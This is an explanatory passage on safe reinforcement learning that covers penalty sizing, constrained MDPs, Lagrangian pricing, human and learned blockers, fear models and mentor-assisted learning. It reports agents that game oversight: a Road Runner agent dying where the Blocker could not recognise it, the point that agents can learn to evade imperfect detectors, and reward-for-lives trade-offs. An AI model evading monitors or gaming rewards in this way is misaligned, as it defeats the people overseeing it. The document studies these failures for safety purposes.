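or the size of R_min if that is larger. A policy that takes more risk than necessary can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary rewards. In some state it also raises the probability of a disaster by at least K, so a penalty P costs it at least K × P there. Once K × P exceeds the largest possible gain, the extra risk can't pay.

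If an owner always puts safety first, no reward function represents her full ranking of lotteries. In a finite MDP, however, a large enough penalty still makes the safest policy best, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies and so there is a smallest nonzero gap between their risks.

The 2023 theorem also included the claim that the Minmax penalty is exact, so that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate it with a small "chain walk" in which every step gives a reward of −1. From the start, action a₁ leads towards the goal with probability 1 − p and straight into the unsafe state with probability p. Action a₂ has these probabilities reversed. The path to the goal passes through one more state, where the agent stays stuck with probability p at each step.

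With p = 0, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away, so entering the unsafe state is better for the agent unless the penalty for doing so exceeds 2. The formula also gives 2. For other values of p, comparing the two actions directly shows that a₁ is better once the penalty exceeds (2 − p)/(1 − p). The diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1 − 2p for any p below 0.5, so the formula's result can be compared with this threshold.

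| p | Penalty actually needed | Minmax formula | Unsafe endings under the safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 | 40% |

The formula always gives a large enough penalty here, but it is exact only in the first row. At p = 0.25, a penalty of 3 already makes the safe action best, which contradicts the second half of the theorem. The formula combines the largest possible gain from taking risks with the smallest possible increase in risk, which may come from different policies.

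Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in a poster also titled *ROSARL*, replaced the theorem's exact formula with a lower and an upper bound. They also state that estimating the exact penalty accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large environments.

An agent in an unknown MDP doesn't know D or K, so the 2023 paper also proposed a simple rule. The agent keeps track of the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This amounts to assuming K = 1, although accidents in a noisy world lower the value estimates and thereby raise the penalty. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents this rule as its main proposal. The rule has no settings to tune and works with any learning algorithm that estimates values.

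The rule can fail when the values under the agent's current policy don't reflect how much reward it would lose by acting safely. In the chain walk with p = 0, an agent that always goes to the unsafe state correctly values the start at −1, and no state has a lower value. The rule therefore sets the penalty at 1, which is half of what is needed and gives the agent no incentive to change its policy.

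In the 2023 experiments the rule did better than this. The simplest experiment used a grid with lava next to the start, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a reward of −0.1 for each step. In a quarter of steps, a random move replaced the agent's choice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 with Q-learning. Small penalties produced policies that often ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they raised the share of random moves from 0 to a quarter and then to half, the agent learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes. It still fell into the lava more often, because some falls from that starting position were unavoidable.

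The main test was a harder version of a task from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots must avoid hazards. The robot drives to a goal, and any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less often than ordinary TRPO or two methods whose explicit safety limits were set to zero collisions. It also collected less reward, partly because the task rewards every movement towards the goal and detours reduce that reward.

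The result depended on collisions ending the episode. In the original task the robot carries on after a collision, so the theorem's assumptions don't hold. The robot still had fewer violations with the learned penalty than with the other methods, but it struggled to earn any reward while avoiding the hazards.

### Why not simply choose a huge penalty?

A penalty that is too small can fail completely, as the robot's does at 0.70. A designer who doesn't know the threshold may therefore be tempted to set the penalty far higher than necessary. One drawback is slower learning. Suppose an action is worthwhile despite a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident with a penalty of 1,000. This risk lowers the action's average reward by only 0.1, but with a learning rate of 0.1, a single accident lowers its Q-value by about 100. The robot then needs about 44 more tries without an accident to bring the estimate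 back to within 1 of its old value. If it now takes the action only when exploring, about once in 30 steps, the recovery lasts around 1,300 steps.

A huge penalty can also make an agent too cautious to complete its task. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water. If the incentive to avoid the water is too strong, the robot keeps so far away that it never reaches the rock.

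The can collector could become just as timid. If every trip from its base earns 2 but carries a 0.1% risk of a fall, then any penalty above 1,998 makes staying at the base the best policy. A designer who chose 10,000 to be safe would get a robot that never leaves its base. The Minmax penalty doesn't prevent this, since it is meant to make the agent minimise risk however much the task is worth. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse. Their method also gives breaking a vase the same penalty as hitting a baby, and they suggest scaling the penalty for lesser harms.

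### Accidents that nobody records

A penalty also depends on a person or sensor detecting the event. If the robot's log records a rescue only with probability p, a penalty of C reduces the reward by only pC per rescue on average. With the usual penalty of 3 and γ = 0.9, this average falls below the threshold of 0.71 when more than about 76% of rescues go unrecorded. The best policy is then to search at low charge.

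In principle she can divide the penalty by p. If the log records one rescue in a hundred, a penalty slightly above 71 is enough. But the robot would then receive that penalty only once in 250 low-charge searches on average, so it would learn slowly. She also has to know p, which she can't work out from the log alone because it doesn't show how many rescues it missed.

False alarms make this worse. If the detector also fires with probability f when the agent does something harmless, the average penalties for the two actions differ by only (p − f)C. Raising C to make up for a poor detector then also increases the penalty for harmless behaviour. And if the agent's actions affect p, the agent can increase its return by learning to avoid detection while continuing the harmful behaviour.

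### Setting a limit instead of a price

Instead of putting a price on each accident, a designer can limit how many there may be. Constrained MDPs work this way. As Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, define them, each cost signal is a number of zero or more at every step, and the agent should

maximise the expected return, subject to (expected discounted sum of costs) ≤ d,

with a separate limit d for each kind of cost. The limit applies to an average. If d is 25, a policy that incurs costs of 0 in half of its runs and 50 in the other half still complies.

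Suppose the can collector's owner allows a long-run average of 0.05 rescues per step. Always searching at low charge leads to 0.133 rescues per step, which exceeds this limit. Always recharging meets the limit but leaves the allowance unused. At low charge, the best policy that depends only on the battery level searches with probability 6/11 and recharges with probability 5/11. This gives exactly 0.05 rescues and 1.692 cans per step.

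An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy without such randomness. With a limit, the robot may have to randomise to use up its allowance, unless it counts its past rescues.

The next table shows that no fixed penalty per rescue makes this policy the only one with the highest score. Each score is the number of cans per step minus the penalties, without discounting.

| Behaviour at low charge | Cans | Rescues | Score at 0.4 per rescue | Score at 0.5 per rescue | Score at 1 per rescue | Score at 1 per rescue above the limit |
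|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always recharge | 1.667 | 0 | 1.667 | 1.667 | **1.667** | 1.667 |
| search 6 times in 11 | 1.692 | 0.05 | 1.672 | 1.667 | 1.642 | **1.692** |
| always search | 1.733 | 0.133 | **1.680** | 1.667 | 1.600 | 1.650 |

Always searching is the best policy when the penalty is below 0.5 per rescue, and always recharging is best when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three policies tie, so the right policy is optimal, but so is one that breaks the limit.

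The last column penalises only the excess over the limit, and the right policy scores highest there. Hazra and colleagues prove a general result like this for problems in which some policy stays strictly within the limits. A fixed penalty on the excess leads to the constrained optimum if it is at least as large as the penalty at which the policies tie, here 0.5. But the excess depends on the whole policy. During a particular rescue, the robot can't tell whether that rescue is one of the allowed ones, so this penalty can't serve as an ordinary reward for a single step.

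Under certain assumptions, a designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the best constrained policy by linear programming. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this result to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The program solves for the share of steps in which the robot takes each action in each state. The averages of cans and rescues are weighted sums of these shares, so the problem is linear.

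### Learning the price

In an unknown MDP, the usual approach is the Lagrangian method. The agent maximises its return minus a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, times its costs. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − d)).

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it, at a rate set by η. The designer must choose the limit, and the program searches for the penalty that enforces it.

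In the can collector example with η = 1, the penalty per rescue starts at 0. At first the robot always searches, its rescues exceed the limit by 0.083 per step, and the penalty rises by that amount each round. Once the penalty passes 0.5, the robot always recharges, and the penalty falls by 0.05 per round until the robot starts searching again. In the long run, the robot searches in three rounds out of eight, with 0.133 rescues per step, and recharges in the other five, with none. The average is exactly the limit of 0.05, but no single round has that rate, and if training stops at the wrong moment, the owner gets a robot that always searches.

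Real policies change more gradually than this, but the same problem occurs. Belouadah and colleagues describe how the penalty weight lags behind the agent's behaviour, so the agent is unsafe while the weight is still low and too cautious once it has grown large. Their method, CSPO, increases the weight by an additional amount as soon as the agent exceeds the limit. This amount is larger for larger violations, and smaller where a small change in the policy has a large effect on costs, to keep the agent from overshooting.

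The experiments compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In some tasks simulated bodies had to run without going too fast, and in others robots had to reach goals or buttons while avoiding hazards. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. The table gives return and cost for five tasks and four methods. PPO-Lag is PPO with a learned penalty weight, IPO uses a penalty that grows steeply as cost nears the limit, and EPO trains a separate network to set the penalty.

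| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 2,755 / 13.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 1,826 / 23.8 | 2,102 / 10.9 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 186 / 27.1 | 1,340 / 12.1 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 1.13 / 34.7 | 0.14 / 24.2 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 20.2 / 24.6 |

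CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, and PPO-Lag did so on five. Of the two penalty methods, IPO stayed within the limit on only one task. EPO stayed within it on eight, but earned less reward than CSPO on eight of the nine.

CSPO wasn't always the best. On HalfCheetah, another method, FOCOPS, did better, with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. The results come from CSPO's own developers, who used one setting for the running tasks and another for the navigation tasks. Some of the uncertainties are large because there were only five runs per task. PPO-Lag's return on Hopper, for example, was 607 ± 475. The comparison also didn't include the simplest alternative, a fixed penalty in the reward.

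### One reward or several signals?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue for keeping everything in one reward. They appeal to the reward hypothesis and point out that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, so the designer of a constrained MDP has two difficult jobs. Researchers also tend to set generous limits, such as the 25 in these benchmarks, and an agent that meets such a limit may still have many accidents. An owner who wants as few accidents as possible can express that directly with a sufficiently large penalty.

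A single reward can even represent a limit on total cost if the state includes the costs so far. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the costs so far plus an estimate of those still to come. In its example, the limit is 25, and the weight is almost 1 for most totals below that, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. The agent therefore loses reward as soon as its estimated total for the current run exceeds the limit, whereas a constrained MDP limits only the average over runs.

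But this weight reverses the sign of every reward, so a reward of −1 at a total cost of 27 becomes +8. The method is therefore safe only if the ordinary rewards are never negative. Multiplying rewards caused a similar problem for the simulated lunar robot.

The argument against a single reward is that the right penalty depends on everything else in the MDP. The can collector's threshold is proportional to the number of cans per search. At γ = 0.9, the penalty of 3 works as long as a search brings fewer than about 8.4 cans. On the morning after an office party, a search might bring 10, and the best policy would then be to search until the battery dies. The designer would have to know about the party in advance or set the penalty so high that the robot is too cautious on other days. A limit of one rescue per 20 steps means the same thing on both days, and the owner can state it without knowing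 how many cans a rescue is worth.

A limit is therefore the better choice when the owner knows how many accidents are acceptable but not how large the penalty for each should be, which is common in an unknown MDP. The program still has to find that penalty, and the Lagrangian method does this by counting accidents. If the penalty starts at 0, the can collector goes through six rounds of rescues before it reaches 0.5.

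## Can an agent learn safety from punishments without first causing the harm?

Under the Lagrangian method, the can collector needs several rounds of rescues before its penalty is high enough to stop them. Setting the right penalty from the start would shorten this period but not eliminate it. The penalty is part of the reward, which the robot receives only after acting, so until its first rescue it behaves the same whether the penalty is 3 or 3,000.

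A model-free agent without prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call this the fundamental problem with learning by trial and error. The similar action may be less harmful. For example, the designer could give the robot a small penalty whenever a wheel comes within 20 centimetres of the top stair, but then she has to know where the stairs are.

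Starting every Q-value at −1,000, so that the agent expects the worst, doesn't help. At low charge, a robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate then keeps repeating whichever action it happened to try first, even if that was a search that ended in a rescue.

### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto illustrate the problem with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a path along the top row takes 17.

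One agent used Q-learning and another used Sarsa, and both moved at random in a tenth of their steps. The Q-learning agent learned the path along the cliff edge and still fell off occasionally. The Sarsa agent learned a longer path and earned more reward during training.

This is because Sarsa's values, unlike Q-learning's, include the effect of the agent's own random moves. On a square next to the cliff, an agent with ε = 0.1 and four possible moves has a 0.025 probability of randomly stepping off. This lowers Sarsa's estimate by about 2.5 for every such square along the path.

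The next table compares the two paths. Its returns are approximate because they count only falls and moves on the path, not detours.

| Share of random moves (ε) | Walks along the edge that end in a fall | Return, edge path | Return, top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | −45 | −20 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | −15.8 | −17.3 |
| 0 | 0% | −13 | −17 |

The edge path becomes the better of the two once ε falls below about 1.6 percent. If exploration fades to zero slowly enough, Sarsa also ends up taking the edge path, and neither agent falls any more because exploration was the only source of randomness. If wind pushed the agent down in one step out of 40, the risk would be part of the transition probabilities, and Q-learning would keep away from the edge too.

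Both agents have to fall off the cliff before they learn any of this. If every Q-value starts at 0, the moves an agent has tried soon look worse than the untried step off the cliff. A table also has a separate entry for each of the 11 squares next to the cliff, so an agent that falls from one square learns nothing about the others. On the start square, one fall isn't enough. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers the estimate for stepping off to about −10, while the best move there is worth −13. As the agent learns this, stepping off looks better again, and the agent falls a second time.

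### A human who blocks the action

Saunders and colleagues tried to punish the agent for harmful actions without letting it carry them out. A human watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect, but the agent still received a penalty for having chosen the catastrophic action. After 4.5 hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained on the human's decisions, replaced the human for the rest of the agent's training.

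Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight by the human and then the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still played well. In Road Runner the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

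Road Runner was harder partly because an agent could score more points by dying at the right moment. It then repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented most of these deaths for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, which presumably looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. Correcting mistakes in those examples took 20 minutes and reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

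Human time limits this method. In Pong, the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 attempts to learn from. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours. The total was this low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, it made only about one attempt in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 attempts at that rate would have taken about 110 days. For a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent may need 100 million frames to find all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

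### Forgetting the punishment

The Blocker remained active throughout, and results from the comparison agents suggest why this was necessary. These agents received a penalty for each catastrophe but were never blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the highest return that any agent achieved, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. (In Space Invaders, the program clipped every reward to +1 or −1, which made such a large penalty impossible.) The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to approach zero in any of the three games.

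To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still protecting it. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions with some randomness.

| Learning | Choice of actions | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| on | random | 0.012 (0.004) |
| on | always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) |
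| off | random | 0.003 (0.001) |
| off | always the most probable action | 0 (0) |

In the standard setting, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choice of actions didn't help as long as learning continued. Turning off learning alone cut the rate to a quarter of that, and the attempts stopped only when learning and randomness were both off. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

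An agent that uses a table doesn't forget in this way, because updating the entry for one state leaves the others unchanged. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains why an agent that uses a network does. Once the agent avoids a danger, it stops collecting data about it, so the danger makes up a shrinking share of the training data. When the last examples of the danger have dropped out of the agent's store of past transitions, nothing keeps the policy from drifting back towards it, however large the original penalty was.

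In a game built to show this, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, and moves left or right by about a hundredth of its width at each step. The reward is higher further up, but the player falls off if she goes too far. The solution is simply to step back whenever she is above a certain point. DQN found a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and fell off again. Similarly, a robot barber rewarded for closer shaves gets steadily higher rewards until it cuts the customer.

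The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a separate store, which it never empties. Half of the fear model's training examples come from this store, however rare catastrophes have become. The program subtracts λF(s′) from the target of each Q-learning update, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

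On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, some agents with a 5-step warning kept failing because by then it was too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning to 20 steps. The simpler remedy of showing the ordinary network its past catastrophes more often brought no improvement.

The Atari results were more mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, fear led to more reward and fewer lost lives, and in Freeway the agent learned to cross a road that ordinary DQN never crossed in the time available. In Seaquest, the agent scored more points but lost lives about as often as before. The researchers suggest it may have found a strategy that trades lives for points, which a stronger fear signal might have made not worthwhile.

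Fear can also make an agent too cautious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, fear lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. In the cliff-walking task, this guarantee would be almost useless because the whole best path lies within one or two steps of the cliff.

The fear model learns from real catastrophes, so it can only prevent repeats. Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent with a model of its world might foresee a catastrophe it had never experienced, much as chemists avoid substances that have never harmed anyone. Thomas and colleagues later tested this idea with the method that looks ten steps ahead and penalises predicted disasters. Their agent committed far fewer violations during training than four model-free safety methods, and earned similar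 or better reward. But it still committed some violations, and it collected its first data by acting at random.

Thomas and colleagues prove that an agent is safe if it considers a set of possible next states that always contains the true one, and assumes the worst of them will occur. The proof doesn't cover the agent they tested, which used the average prediction because assuming the worst made it too cautious to explore enough.

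### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A Pong agent that forgets a danger can relearn it by causing another catastrophe. The can collector gets no second try after falling down the stairwell unless someone repairs it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most reinforcement learning theory excludes such cases. The usual guarantees hold for agents that try essentially every behaviour and can always recover from the bad ones.

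These guarantees concern regret, the difference between the total reward of a reference policy, often the best one, and that of the agent. Typical guarantees say that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Over a million steps, this could mean 1,000 mistakes that each lose 1 unit of reward, an average loss of only 0.001 per step. That is excellent for a robot that sometimes misses a can. But if one mistake in the first hour ends all later rewards, regret grows in proportion to how long the robot would otherwise have operated.

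*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways theorists avoid this problem. Some reset the agent regularly, some assume that it can get from any state to any other, and some compare it only with what the best policy could still achieve from the agent's present state. By that last standard, a robot at the bottom of the stairs counts as performing optimally, because no policy could get any reward there.

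Without such an assumption, no learner can do well in every world. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The robot must go through one of two doors and can never come back. It will earn 1 per step behind the good door and nothing behind the other. The good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other. If the robot picks the left door with probability p, its expected total over T steps is pT in the first world and (1−p)T in the second. These add up to T, so in at least one world its expected total is no more than T/2, although going through the good door would earn T.

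A better learning algorithm can't change this, because the robot has nothing to learn from before it chooses. Staying outside, if that were allowed, wouldn't solve the problem either, because the robot would miss the good door in both worlds. However large the penalty behind the bad door, the robot still can't tell which door is bad before it chooses. It can do better only if it has information about the doors that doesn't come from walking through them.

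### What somebody must know beforehand

An agent can often get such information most easily from a simulator, where violations do no damage, as *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Developers often train on many different simulators so that the policy works in varied conditions, but the agent still learns to avoid only the dangers those simulators contain. Saunders and colleagues doubt that simulators can represent people well enough, because people change their behaviour in response to the agent, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

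Another approach is to start from a policy that is known to be safe. Plaut and colleagues cite two algorithms, from 2021 and 2024, that keep within safety limits that are initially unknown. Both need regular resets, an agent that can observe the quantities being limited, and a starting policy that stays strictly within the limits. The margin between that policy and the limits leaves room for experiments. Suppose the owner allows 0.05 rescues a day on average, the safe policy needs 0.01, and each day ends after one rescue at the latest. The robot can then spend 4 percent of its days on an untried policy, even if every one of those days ends in a rescue. With a limit of zero, there is no margin, so this calculation allows no experiments.

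A safety filter checks each action just before the agent carries it out, and replaces it if necessary. One such method, ATACOM, converts the agent's choices into movements that keep the robot within its constraints. Researchers have used it to continue training a real robot at air hockey. The filter requires constraints that are known or estimated from data, and at least a rough model of how the robot moves. It also slows learning. *Directional Constraints* reports that the filter hampers exploration, especially early in training, and that estimating unknown constraints may restrict exploration further.

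Demonstrations can replace the most dangerous stage of learning, the start, when the agent knows nothing. If a person steers the robot around the office for a week, it can copy her and never take a random step near the stairs. But a robot that drifts slightly off the demonstrated route may reach a spot the person never visited, where it has nothing to copy. Saunders and colleagues add that later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous behaviour back, so they see demonstrations as a useful addition to human blocking, not a replacement for it.

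Recent methods often let the agent explore while keeping track of what it doesn't know. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw several models of the world that fit the data so far and require the agent's plan to be safe in all of them. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested the method in simulation and on real robots. Such a guarantee depends on whether the sampled models include the danger. If a given hazard exists in 5 percent of the models that fit the data, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 independently drawn models includes it.

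In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a ground robot must reach a goal although its movements are partly random. It estimates how dangerous each place is from measurements nearby, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process. It reached the goal more often than the robots it was compared with and had far fewer safety violations. The paper attributes the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process, which determine, for instance, how far a measurement in one place applies to its surroundings. Somebody has to choose those settings before the robot has explored the place, so the method still relies on prior knowledge.

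### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for help doesn't need all this knowledge at the start. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the agent can ask a mentor at any step, and she shows what she would do in that situation. The share of steps in which the agent asks should approach zero, so that it becomes independent over time. Its safety over its whole life should also come close to the mentor's, which requires more than a shrinking average risk per step.

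Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides all possible situations into small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent tell which is safe in the next.

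Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent acts a million times but asks only 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrongly in about half of the others, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If a wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one throughout is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

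The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. It must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, such as "stay at least x metres from any stairs" with x unknown, and an agent must be able to learn that class when mistakes are harmless. What the mentor does in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the agent would need a description of the images that treats the two spots as different.

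The agent estimates the mentor's policy and takes the action this estimate suggests if the mentor has recommended that action in a similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its estimate. Mistakes therefore become rare, and those that remain happen in situations similar to ones where the same action was right, which limits their risk. The agent never observes a reward or a penalty, and learns only from what the mentor does.

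In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent in an unknown, unbounded world without resets. The result doesn't contradict "Heaven or Hell", because the mentor supplies the missing information about the doors.

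The number of questions may still be large. If n numbers describe a situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question over T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, this is 3 percent of a million steps for n = 1, 10 percent for n = 2 and 53 percent for n = 10. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so under this bound an agent that treats each pixel as a separate dimension could still have to ask at almost every step.

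The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because an agent that matches a careless mentor is careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use an agent where no reliably safe mentor exists. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. The person watching Pong needed 0.8 seconds per observation, which was possible because the researchers had slowed the game down. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds.
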